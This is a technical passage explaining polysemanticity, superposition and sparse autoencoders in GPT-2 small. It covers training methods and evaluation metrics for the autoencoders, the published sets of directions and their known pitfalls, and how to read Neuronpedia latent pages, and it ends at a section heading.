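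Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings generalise to real networks. They expect superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. In support, they note that the later layers of the image model InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons, perhaps because those layers represent rarer things. They also describe neurons in the first MLP layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic. Both observations fit the theory, but they don't rule out other causes, because neither involves counting the features.

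GPT-2 small's vocabulary is another reason to suspect superposition. The model has 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions, and exactly one token is present at each position, so token identity is very sparse. If the identity of each token counts as a feature, the stream begins with about 65 features per dimension. But tokens share many properties, such as language or part of speech, and a smaller number of shared features might account for most of what the vectors contain.

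### Rotation and chance

A neuron can also be polysemantic when there are enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Suppose two features have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are at right angles, so each feature has zero projection onto the other's direction, but a neuron on the second axis has an activation of 0.71 for each feature. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition, because rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make both neurons monosemantic without losing any information.

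*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity as essentially a consequence of describing the same point in different coordinates. That is a good explanation for the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, but a weaker one for MLP neurons, which do form a privileged basis. The paper concedes that GELU concentrates meaning in individual neurons to some extent.

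Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues propose in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that unrelated features can end up sharing a neuron by chance. Weights start out random, so each feature begins slightly more correlated with one neuron than with the others. Training strengthens that link, and a penalty on activations in their toy model weakens the rest until a single neuron represents the feature. If two features start out most correlated with the same neuron, it may end up representing both.

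With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being most strongly associated with the same neuron, which gives about eight collisions. In about half of them, the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, so the ReLU at the output can keep them apart and training creates no pressure to move them to separate neurons. We should therefore expect about four polysemantic neurons, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. With only 256 neurons, the expected number would be about 64. The paper's experiments roughly matched this prediction.

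In this toy model, only one feature is ever present at a time, so two features can share a neuron without interfering with each other. If features sometimes occurred together, training would favor separate neurons more strongly. GPT-2 small's neurons also can't have large negative activations, so two features could not share one of them in quite this way. Even with these limits, the model shows that a polysemantic neuron is not proof that the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

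The three explanations are compatible, and all of them could apply to the same model. They differ in what they predict and in how much an analyst would gain by switching from neurons to directions:

| Cause of polysemantic neurons | Do the feature directions overlap? | Effect of adding neurons | Are directions better units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | Yes, and no rotation can prevent it | Fewer polysemantic neurons, and eventually almost none | Yes, and there must be more of them than dimensions |
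| Features rotated away from the axes | No | None in particular | Yes, but one set of perpendicular directions is enough |
| Chance during training | Only where features collided | Fewer, but some remain even with room to spare | Only slightly, since most features have their own neuron |

Adding neurons doesn't easily show whether neurons become polysemantic for lack of room (superposition) or by chance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that toy models with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, which both explanations predict. Telling them apart would require checking whether polysemantic neurons persist once neurons outnumber features, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Comparing training runs is not decisive either, because chance groupings of features should differ from run to run, but those caused by superposition may differ too.

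In GPT-2 small, the case for studying directions is therefore strongest in the residual stream, where the freedom to rotate the basis is enough by itself to make single coordinates poor units of analysis. For MLP neurons, the case depends on how much superposition there is. If there is a lot, the 3,072 neurons in each layer are too few for each feature to have its own.

Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs can all share a single word form. A neuron that is active for river banks and savings banks might simply detect the word "bank".

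### Why the top examples can mislead

The opposite mistake is to see one meaning where there are several. People usually interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this method on BERT, an earlier language model with the same width as GPT-2 small (768). In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set on its own would have suggested a clear interpretation.

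To check how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and took one vector per sentence from the last layer. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random selections. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

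Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Annotators also contributed, because some found patterns far more readily than others.

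Some directions were consistent across datasets. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. A steady trend would occur by chance with a probability of 1.7% in one dataset and about one in 13 million in four independent ones.

The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output, not hidden units of an MLP. No activation function acts on them separately, so it is not surprising that they did no better than random directions, and MLP neurons might do better. But the result does undermine the common argument that a published direction is meaningful because its top examples share a topic, such as law. Most random directions in BERT would pass that test too. Including examples from several datasets and from weaker activations makes the test harder, and a comparison with random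 directions shows how much of a good result comes from the space itself.

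## How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions, called its *dictionary*, by training to rebuild each recorded activation as a sum of just a few of them. The idea dates from the 1990s and was influential in image processing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied SAEs mainly to the residual streams of two Pythia models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied them to the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), from OpenAI, trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and developed a recipe that researchers still build on.

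### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation at one chosen place in the model for every token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion recorded activations and found that more data made the resulting directions subjectively easier to interpret.

The SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list z of latent activations, and its decoder turns z into an approximation x̂ of the original:

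z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

For GPT-2 small's residual stream, x has 768 entries, while z has one entry per latent, often tens of thousands. Each latent has 768 encoder weights (a row of W_enc), a bias (an entry of b_enc) and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec). With d₁, d₂ and so on for the decoder directions, the second equation becomes

x̂ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

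A latent is therefore built like a neuron, but it isn't part of the language model, and training keeps most latents at zero on any given token. The original form of the training loss is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, the sum of the latents' absolute values, which here is just the sum of the latents because the ReLU keeps them from being negative. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Without such a penalty, the problem has no unique solution, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same activation in infinitely many ways.

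Training also has to keep every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could double a decoder vector and halve the latent's activation, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Finding the sparsest combination of directions exactly is computationally very hard, and the encoder approximates the solution with one matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to more powerful methods, partly because it scales to large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful method could recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

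### A reconstruction with two active latents

This invented example uses an SAE with three dimensions and three latents. If x = (3, 1, 1.3) and b_pre = (0.4, 0.2, 1), the encoder receives x − b_pre = (2.6, 0.8, 0.3).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Before the ReLU | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75, 0) | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25, 0) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
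| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |

The decoder adds 1.9 × (1, 0, 0), 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b_pre, which gives x̂ = (2.84, 0.92, 1). The error is x − x̂ = (0.16, 0.08, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.122. Most of this error arises because latent 3's bias kept it off, even though a little of its direction was present. With λ = 0.1, the L1 penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 and the total loss is 0.402.

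### Why a latent has two directions

The projections of (2.6, 0.8, 0.3) onto the three decoder directions are 2.6, 2.2 and 0.3, but the latents' activations are 1.9, 0.9 and 0. Part of the difference comes from the biases, and the rest comes from the overlap between the decoder directions of latents 1 and 2, which have a cosine of 0.6. If only latent 2's feature were present, at strength 1, the projection onto latent 1's decoder direction would still be 0.6. This doesn't add to latent 1's activation, because the dot product of latent 1's encoder weights with latent 2's decoder direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. For that dot product to be zero, the encoder weights have to point somewhat away from latent 1's own decoder direction (the cosine between the two is 0.8).

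The encoder direction is therefore better for detecting a feature, and the decoder direction is better for adding it to the residual stream or removing it. A real dictionary has tens of thousands of decoder directions in 768 dimensions, so no encoder direction can be perpendicular to the decoder directions of all the other features. It can only reduce the most harmful overlaps, and the bias has to suppress much of the remaining interference.

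Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be very similar to the direction that defines it, and sharing the weights also halved the memory needed. Sharing did not hurt performance on the residual stream, though they saw some drop in performance on MLP activations. Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction but let the two diverge during training.

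### Shrinkage and TopK

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak as well as turning others off. Suppose a feature is present at strength g, and one latent with the right decoder direction represents it with activation a. The loss is then

(g − a)² + λa,

which is smallest at a = g − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best activation is 4.8 for a feature of strength 5 and 0.8 for one of strength 1. A feature of strength 0.2 disappears entirely. This effect, *shrinkage*, removes the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose the largest share.

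*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* gives this derivation and measures the effect in Pythia-70m. Reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last layer. Giving each latent an adjustable scale and training those scales without the penalty cut the squared error by 6% and the damage to the model's predictions by 16%. The derivation is incomplete, because it implies that how often a latent fires shouldn't affect the correction it needs, but latents that fired more often needed larger corrections.

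Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and limited the number of active latents directly. Their *TopK* encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

The loss is only the squared error. In the example above with k = 2, the encoder would compute 2, 1 and 0.3, keep the first two values and drop the last. The squared error would fall from 0.122 to 0.09, because no penalty would shrink the two active latents below the values that minimize the error. With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents. Latent 3 would be active at 0.3 on a token where latent 1 or latent 2 was below 0.3.

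Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and searching for the activation values that minimised reconstruction error. For L1-trained SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, while TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Using the corrected values closed only part of the performance gap between the two designs, so shrinkage can't be the only reason TopK does better.

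### Latents that never fire and latents that nearly always fire

A *dead* latent never fires. In practice, Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. Such latents rarely recover on their own, because a small change to an inactive latent's encoder weights leaves its activation at zero and doesn't change the loss. In a GPT-2 small SAE with about two million latents, up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures.

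Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the SAE represented badly. Gao and colleagues combine the parallel starting directions with an extra loss term, which trains the dead latents closest to firing, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was used to analyse GPT-4. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines another cause of dead latents, extreme activation values on a few coordinates. GPT-2 small's residual stream has such coordinates.

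*Dense* latents have the opposite problem. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use the term for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Gao and colleagues found the same ones repeatedly in different SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

| What the latent responds to | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|
| Late positions in the text | about 40% |
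| Early positions, except the first | about 35% |
| The first token | about 30% |
| Repetitive text, such as lists of dates | about 20% |

The last two descriptions fit only the strongest activations. The first-token latent also fires weakly on many later tokens. Gao and colleagues could see no pattern in these weak activations and suspected interference. The first-token and repetition latents each always seemed to come with a second latent that had a nearly opposite decoder direction and no clear meaning. Gao and colleagues guessed that these second latents were a training failure and that they cancelled false activations.

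Sun and colleagues explain dense latents differently. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent both directions along a line. They found such pairs in GPT-2 and in Google's Gemma 2 2B, then used layer 25 of Gemma to test whether dense latents come from the training method. When they removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned far fewer dense latents. Removing an equal number of other directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model's activations contain signals that are present most of the time, though it doesn't show that each signal has a simple meaning.

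Some do have a known function. One pair in Gemma works much like the uncertainty neurons in GPT-2. It tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is, and removing it made the model more certain. This effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the final normalisation fixed.

### L0, variance explained and loss increase

Researchers commonly report three numbers for an SAE.

- **L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. With TopK it is k.
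- **Variance explained** is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 100 and the SAE gives 15, the SAE explains 85% of the variance.
- **Loss increase** is how much worse the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x while it runs. If its loss rises from 3.3 to 3.5, the increase is 0.2.

Some papers convert the loss increase to a percentage by comparing it with the damage from setting the activation to zero. This makes almost any SAE look good, because zeroing the activation ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, but they estimated that putting its reconstructions into GPT-4 made the model only as good at prediction as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

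An SAE can score perfectly on all three measures and still explain nothing. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation would have an L0 of 1, 100% of variance explained and no loss increase, but it would only list the activations. Gao and colleagues make this point about sparsity and reconstruction, and it applies equally to the loss increase.

Real SAEs can also improve on one metric without becoming easier to interpret. Merging two features that often occur together, such as "court" and "contract", into one latent lowers L0 but makes the latent less specific. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the wrong L0 leads an SAE to learn incorrect features. Variance explained depends most on how well an SAE captures large components of the stream, which may not be the ones that matter to the prediction. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the first token's stream vector is more than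 ten times as long as the others. SAEs reconstruct it with especially low relative error, yet replacing it with its reconstruction hurts the model's performance more than the same replacement at other positions.

A low loss increase shows that the sum x̂ is accurate, but not that the individual latents are interpretable. For example, an autoencoder could use two latents for each of the stream's 768 coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would reconstruct the stream exactly, with zero loss increase, but its latents would be no more interpretable than the coordinates. In this example, a high L0 of about 768 would reveal the problem.

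Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the SAE and its data, generally did not track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead combined reconstruction error with manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models with known features.

### Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small

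Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream after layer 8, three quarters of the way through the model. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without being too specialised in predicting the next token, and SAEs on the last layer had seemed worse in early tests. They used text in 64-token pieces, far shorter than GPT-2 small can process, so "late positions" in the table of dense latents means late in a 64-token piece. Before training, they subtracted each activation vector's mean and scaled the result to length 1, which stops the very long first-token vectors from dominating the squared error.

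They compared TopK with the L1-trained ReLU design, ProLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, and the gated SAE from *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). The gated SAE avoids shrinkage by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are. With 32,768 latents, TopK rebuilt activations more accurately than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about as accurately as the gated SAE. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK had the smallest loss increase for a given L0. The comparison seems fair, since the researchers tried several learning rates and penalties for each alternative, and the alternatives had no more dead latents than TopK.

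Adding latents also reduced the error much faster on GPT-2 small's activations than on random 768-dimensional vectors. The error fell roughly in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power −0.26 for the activations and −0.04 for the random vectors. Ten times as many latents would therefore remove about 45% of the error on the activations and 9% on the random vectors, leaving aside any error that no dictionary can remove. This shows that the stream has structure a dictionary can capture, but not that people can understand that structure.

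Gao and colleagues therefore tested the latents in other ways. In one test, they collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, and checked how well the best single latent could solve each. TopK generally did better than ReLU, and both did much better than single coordinates of the stream. The test takes little compute, but it relies on the researchers knowing which features the model ought to have.

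Another test used simple text patterns to predict when a latent fires. An automatic method built patterns of words and wildcards from up to 16 examples, and the researchers measured both *precision* (how often the latent fires when the pattern matches) and *recall* (how often the pattern matches when the latent fires). They measured both because recall alone can mislead. For example, in earlier OpenAI work, an explanation that covered every "stop" scored highly for a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". At a similar L0, TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents and at least 0.9 times the precision.

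The patterns are too simple to capture most of what latents do. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with activations predicted from the patterns, the best SAEs beat a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. In the 2025 version of their paper, they add that the patterns still left most of the SAE's reconstruction unexplained.

The remaining test removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread across the scores of all vocabulary tokens, at that position and later ones. The measure would be 100% if every score changed equally and close to zero if only one changed. Removing a latent scored 10% to 14%, while removing a single coordinate of the stream scored about 60%. Random changes would score about 64%. The effect of removing a latent is fairly concentrated, as one would expect if the latent stood for something specific.

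Larger dictionaries generally did better on all these tests, but the best number of active latents depended on the test:

| Test | Effect of more active latents |
|---|---|
| Solving classification tasks with one latent | Better at first, then worse |
| Predicting latents from text patterns | Worse |
| Concentrated effects on token scores | Better, until about 512 |

At k = 512, many latents became dense and harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues suspect that an SAE with so many active latents can do well by learning the few hundred directions with the most variance, much as principal component analysis would. Their informal impression was that most latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs were interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations.

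### Later designs

TopK uses exactly k latents on every token, however complicated the text is, which Gao and colleagues considered probably suboptimal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. With k = 32 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the top 32,000, so one token might use 10 latents and another 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that a token's latents don't depend on the rest of its batch. BatchTopK gave better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. The paper did not directly test whether people could interpret the latents, but argued that they should be about as interpretable as TopK's because the two methods are similar.

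*JumpReLU* SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay as they are, which avoids shrinkage without fixing the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art in 2025. BatchTopK was still in use in 2026, as the basis of a new design in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and as a benchmark in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. *AbsTopK* (2025) modifies TopK to keep the values that are largest in absolute size, so a latent can be negative. One latent could then represent two opposite directions, which would take two latents in the earlier designs.

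## The published sets of directions for GPT-2 small

Several groups have published SAEs for GPT-2 small, so few researchers who study directions in the model need to train their own. Neuronpedia lists seven sets of directions, which come from OpenAI, the researcher Joseph Bloom, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Liu and Han, and a paper on attention. OpenAI and Neuronpedia have also published catalogues of the MLP neurons, which researchers can compare with these directions.

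| Date | Author | Method | Where the activations come from | In the residual stream? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Explanations of neurons | Neuron activations | No |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | SAE | Neuron activations; MLP output | No |
| February 2024 | Bloom | SAE | Stream before each layer | Yes |
| March 2024 | Attention paper | SAE | Attention's output | No |
| May 2024 | Apollo Research | SAE, trained end to end | Stream, including layer 6 | Yes |
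| June 2024 | OpenAI ("version 5") | SAE | Stream after each layer; attention's output; MLP output | Partly |
| July 2024 | Bloom | SAEs for studying feature splitting | Stream at layer 8 | Yes |
| November 2026 | Liu and Han | Independent component analysis | Stream after each layer | Yes |
| November 2026 | Neuronpedia | Catalogue of neurons | Neuron activations | No |

Neuronpedia lists no authors for the attention set, whose paper was under peer review. Apollo Research trained its SAEs "end to end", meaning that they were trained to preserve the model's final output as well as the activation itself. Bloom's second set is about feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of one broad one. Independent component analysis is an older statistical method for finding directions whose projections are as unlike a bell curve as possible.

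Three of the sets cover the stream at every layer, with very different settings:

| | Bloom, February 2024 | OpenAI, version 5 | Liu and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions per layer | 24,576 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 768 |
| Type | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK | Independent components |
| Text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | OpenWebText | 5.5 million tokens of the Pile |
| Longest text, in tokens | 128 | 64 | 1,024 |

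OpenWebText is a public imitation of the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The settings for version 5 come from pages such as Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, which covers the larger SAE for the stream after layer 0. A Hugging Face copy that works with the SAE Lens library also includes the smaller size for the stream. Neuronpedia has both sizes for attention's output, and its page *2-MLP_32K-OAI* describes an SAE of the smaller size for an MLP's output. OpenAI's own repository, *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), also includes a program for viewing the latents.

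The figures for independent component analysis come from Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, which describes a downloadable fit with 768 components in each of the twelve layers. In their paper, Liu and Han used one million activations per layer, and ten of the twelve layers passed their convergence test. The paper's results therefore may not describe the downloadable fit exactly.

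Neuronpedia's list leaves out the Hugging Face collection *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders*, which has SAEs for the residual stream before a layer and for the MLP's output. Each SAE was trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText.

### Neuron space and the residual stream

OpenAI's December 2023 release has 32,768 latents per layer at each of two sites, the neuron activations and the MLP's output. Neuronpedia first displayed only the neuron-activation latents, which its *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* labels "MLP Post" (mlp.hook_post in TransformerLens). Each of their decoder directions has 3,072 entries, so it is not a direction in the residual stream, and analysts cannot compare it directly with one from Bloom's set.

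Multiplying such a direction by the MLP's output matrix gives the 768 numbers that the latent writes to the stream, but it changes lengths as well as angles. If one direction of length 1 becomes a vector of length 4 and another becomes one of length 0.5, the first latent adds a vector eight times as long to the stream at the same activation. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 before comparing them would hide this difference.

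Directions for the MLP's output need no conversion, because that output already has the stream's 768 coordinates, but they describe only what one layer adds. Suppose layer 3 adds a direction for "this text is about law" to the stream and later layers don't change it. An SAE trained on the stream before layer 8 can learn that direction, but an SAE trained on layer 7's MLP output can't, because that output doesn't contain it.

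The sets that do lie in the stream also number their layers differently. Bloom numbers each SAE by the layer after the point it reads from, while OpenAI and Liu and Han use the layer before. Bloom's layer 8 therefore describes the same activations as OpenAI's layer 7, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues on the stream after layer 8 correspond to Bloom's layer 9. Bloom's layer 0 describes only the sum of the token and position vectors, before any attention or MLP has run.

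Some sets also need preprocessed activations. Liu and Han's fit requires activations of length 1, and Gao and colleagues subtracted each activation's mean before scaling it to that length. Either set would still produce numbers from unprocessed activations, but those numbers would be misleading.

### Catalogues of neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI later released explanations for GPT-2 small's neurons, on 5 July 2023. It used a slightly different method and warned that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

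The release has two files for each neuron. One contains passages of text with the neuron's activation at every token. In the GPT-2 XL release, these include the passages with the highest activations, random passages from several ranges of activation, and passages chosen entirely at random. The other file contains explanations written by a language model, each with a score that measures how well a model can predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone.

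These activations have the small GELU error that OpenAI disclosed in August 2023. According to OpenAI's correction, which Ecosyste.ms preserves, the error exceeds 0.025 for one activation in ten and 0.084 for one in a hundred. An error of that size hardly matters at an activation of 3, so the top passages for a neuron should be almost unaffected, but results that depend on values near zero are less reliable.

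Neuronpedia's catalogue of November 2026 lists the neurons on the same site as the SAE latents, which makes it easier to look up a neuron and a latent side by side. A fair comparison also needs the same text, the same number of examples and the same model to write the explanations for both.

### Bloom's residual-stream set

Bloom trained 12 SAEs on the residual stream, one for each layer, and released them with a blog post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Each SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 for each dimension of the stream. Together they have 294,912 latents, eight times the number of MLP neurons in the model.

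The SAEs use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, with separate encoder and decoder weights. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the L1 coefficient was 0.00008 and the learning rate was 0.0004. Bloom kept activations from about 500,000 tokens in memory and shuffled them, refilling the store whenever half had been used. Without shuffling, a training step could consist mostly of neighbouring tokens from the same text.

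Bloom also initialized the bias b_pre to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme activations affect it much less than they affect the mean. This initialization seemed to prevent dense latents, which had made the statistics of earlier SAEs deceptively good.

Training one SAE took about three hours. A week earlier, an SAE with about 50,000 latents had needed 20 hours and a billion tokens to reach similar results. These are the results for the published set:

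| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that fire | Loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.1% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 |
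| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

The unmodified model has a loss of about 3.3. Replacing the stream before layer 11 with its SAE reconstruction raises the loss by about 0.27, so the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a quarter. Each figure is for one SAE used alone, and using all twelve at once would probably raise the loss more. The increase at layer 0 is too small to measure from these figures because Bloom gives the original loss to only one decimal place.

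Variance explained predicts the loss increase poorly here. The layer 11 SAE explains more variance than the layer 10 SAE but increases the loss more. The layer 3 SAE also explains more variance than any of the SAEs for the next six layers, but it results in a higher loss.

L0 rises through most of the model. Bloom passes on Georg Lang's explanation that activations get larger in later layers. If they double, the squared error grows fourfold but the L1 penalty only doubles, so a fixed penalty weight enforces sparsity less strongly. This can't be the full explanation, because L0 drops sharply at layer 10. Later layers may also contain more features per token.

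Activation values are not comparable across layers. Dividing the average sum of the latents' activations by L0, the average number of active latents, gives an average activation of about 0.4 for an active latent in layer 0 and 4.6 in layer 11. An activation of 4 is therefore about ten times the average in layer 0 but slightly below average in layer 11.

### An error in the code for dead latents

In the SAEs for the first four layers, between 14% and 20% of latents are dead. Bloom tried to revive them with *ghost gradients*, a technique from Anthropic that adds a loss term for any latent that has not fired for 5,000 training steps. The term trains the latent to reconstruct the SAE's current error.

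The ReLU gives a dead latent no gradient, so the ghost gradients method replaces the ReLU with an exponential in the extra term. An input of −2 then gives 0.135 and an input of −1.9 gives 0.150, which provides a gradient to train on. Bloom's code applied the exponential after the ReLU instead of replacing the ReLU. Both inputs became 0 and then 1, so the encoder weights of dead latents still got no gradient.

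Someone pointed out the mistake the day after the post appeared. Bloom ran further tests and found that the later layers had few dead latents mainly because the dictionaries were smaller than in earlier runs. The tests also showed that a correct version of the technique does reduce the number of dead latents. Bloom still considered the SAEs quite good. The error left some of the dictionary unused in early layers but is no reason to distrust the latents that do fire.

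### Longer texts

More seriously for users, the losses in the table hold only for texts of up to 128 tokens, an eighth of what GPT-2 small can process. Another researcher tested two of the SAEs on longer OpenWebText passages and found a loss of 6.45 for layer 1 and 4.38 for layer 7, compared with Bloom's 3.33 and 3.45. The researcher reproduced Bloom's results by cutting the passages to 128 tokens.

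The likely cause is GPT-2's table of position vectors, because the SAEs' training data didn't include the vectors for positions beyond 128. Version 5 could have the same problem from position 65 onwards, since OpenAI trained it on shorter texts. Anyone who applies these directions to long documents should first check how well they reconstruct the activations.

### Reading a Neuronpedia page

Neuronpedia has a page for each latent. Neuronpedia's entry for latent 2981 in Bloom's layer 11 SAE is one of the clearer examples:

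| Part of the page | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 11-RES-JB, 2981 | Layer, residual stream, Bloom's initials, latent number |
| Explanation | "references to rankings or lists of top entities" | GPT-3.5 Turbo's description of the latent |
| Positive logits | "ottest" 1.15, "Worst" 1.08, "safest" 1.05, "happiest" 1.04 | The tokens it promotes most |
| Negative logits | "displayText" −0.84, "bol" −0.78, "icum" −0.78 | The tokens it suppresses most |
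| Activations density | 0.260% | It fires on about one token in 385 |
| Prompts | 24,576 passages of 128 tokens | The text sample behind the page, about 3.1 million tokens |

A page also shows the *top activations*, the passages on which the latent was most active. They are the main evidence for the explanation. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, says that GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 receives the top activations and describes what they have in common. For latent 2981, a second model, GPT-4o mini, gave nearly the same description as the first. Some explanations have a score out of 100.

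To find the promoted tokens, Neuronpedia takes the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with each token's output vector. The value of 1.08 for "Worst" is the effect of one unit of activation on that token's logit, before the final LayerNorm rescales it. If the latent had an activation of 10 and the stream's final standard deviation were 8, the latent would directly raise the logit for "Worst" by 10 × 1.08 / 8 = 1.35. This latent's promoted tokens fit the explanation well, since superlatives are common in rankings. "Ottest" is presumably the end of "hottest".

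The suppressed tokens have no obvious theme, which is normal. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a post about the latents in Bloom's layer 8 SAE, notes that a latent's promoted and suppressed tokens rarely both make sense.

Density helps spot latents that are unlikely to be specific. In Bloom's experience, most latents in a good SAE fire on fewer than one token in a thousand, and those that fire on more than one in a hundred are suspect. A few dense latents are reasonable, such as one for tokens that begin with a space. Latent 2981 fires more often than most, but still on well under one token in a hundred.

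The page can also show which neurons are correlated with the latent, meaning they tend to be active on the same tokens. These correlations are a useful starting point for connecting directions to neurons, but a correlated neuron doesn't necessarily write the latent's direction. It might read that direction, or the neuron and the latent might both respond to the same earlier signal.

### When the explanation doesn't fit

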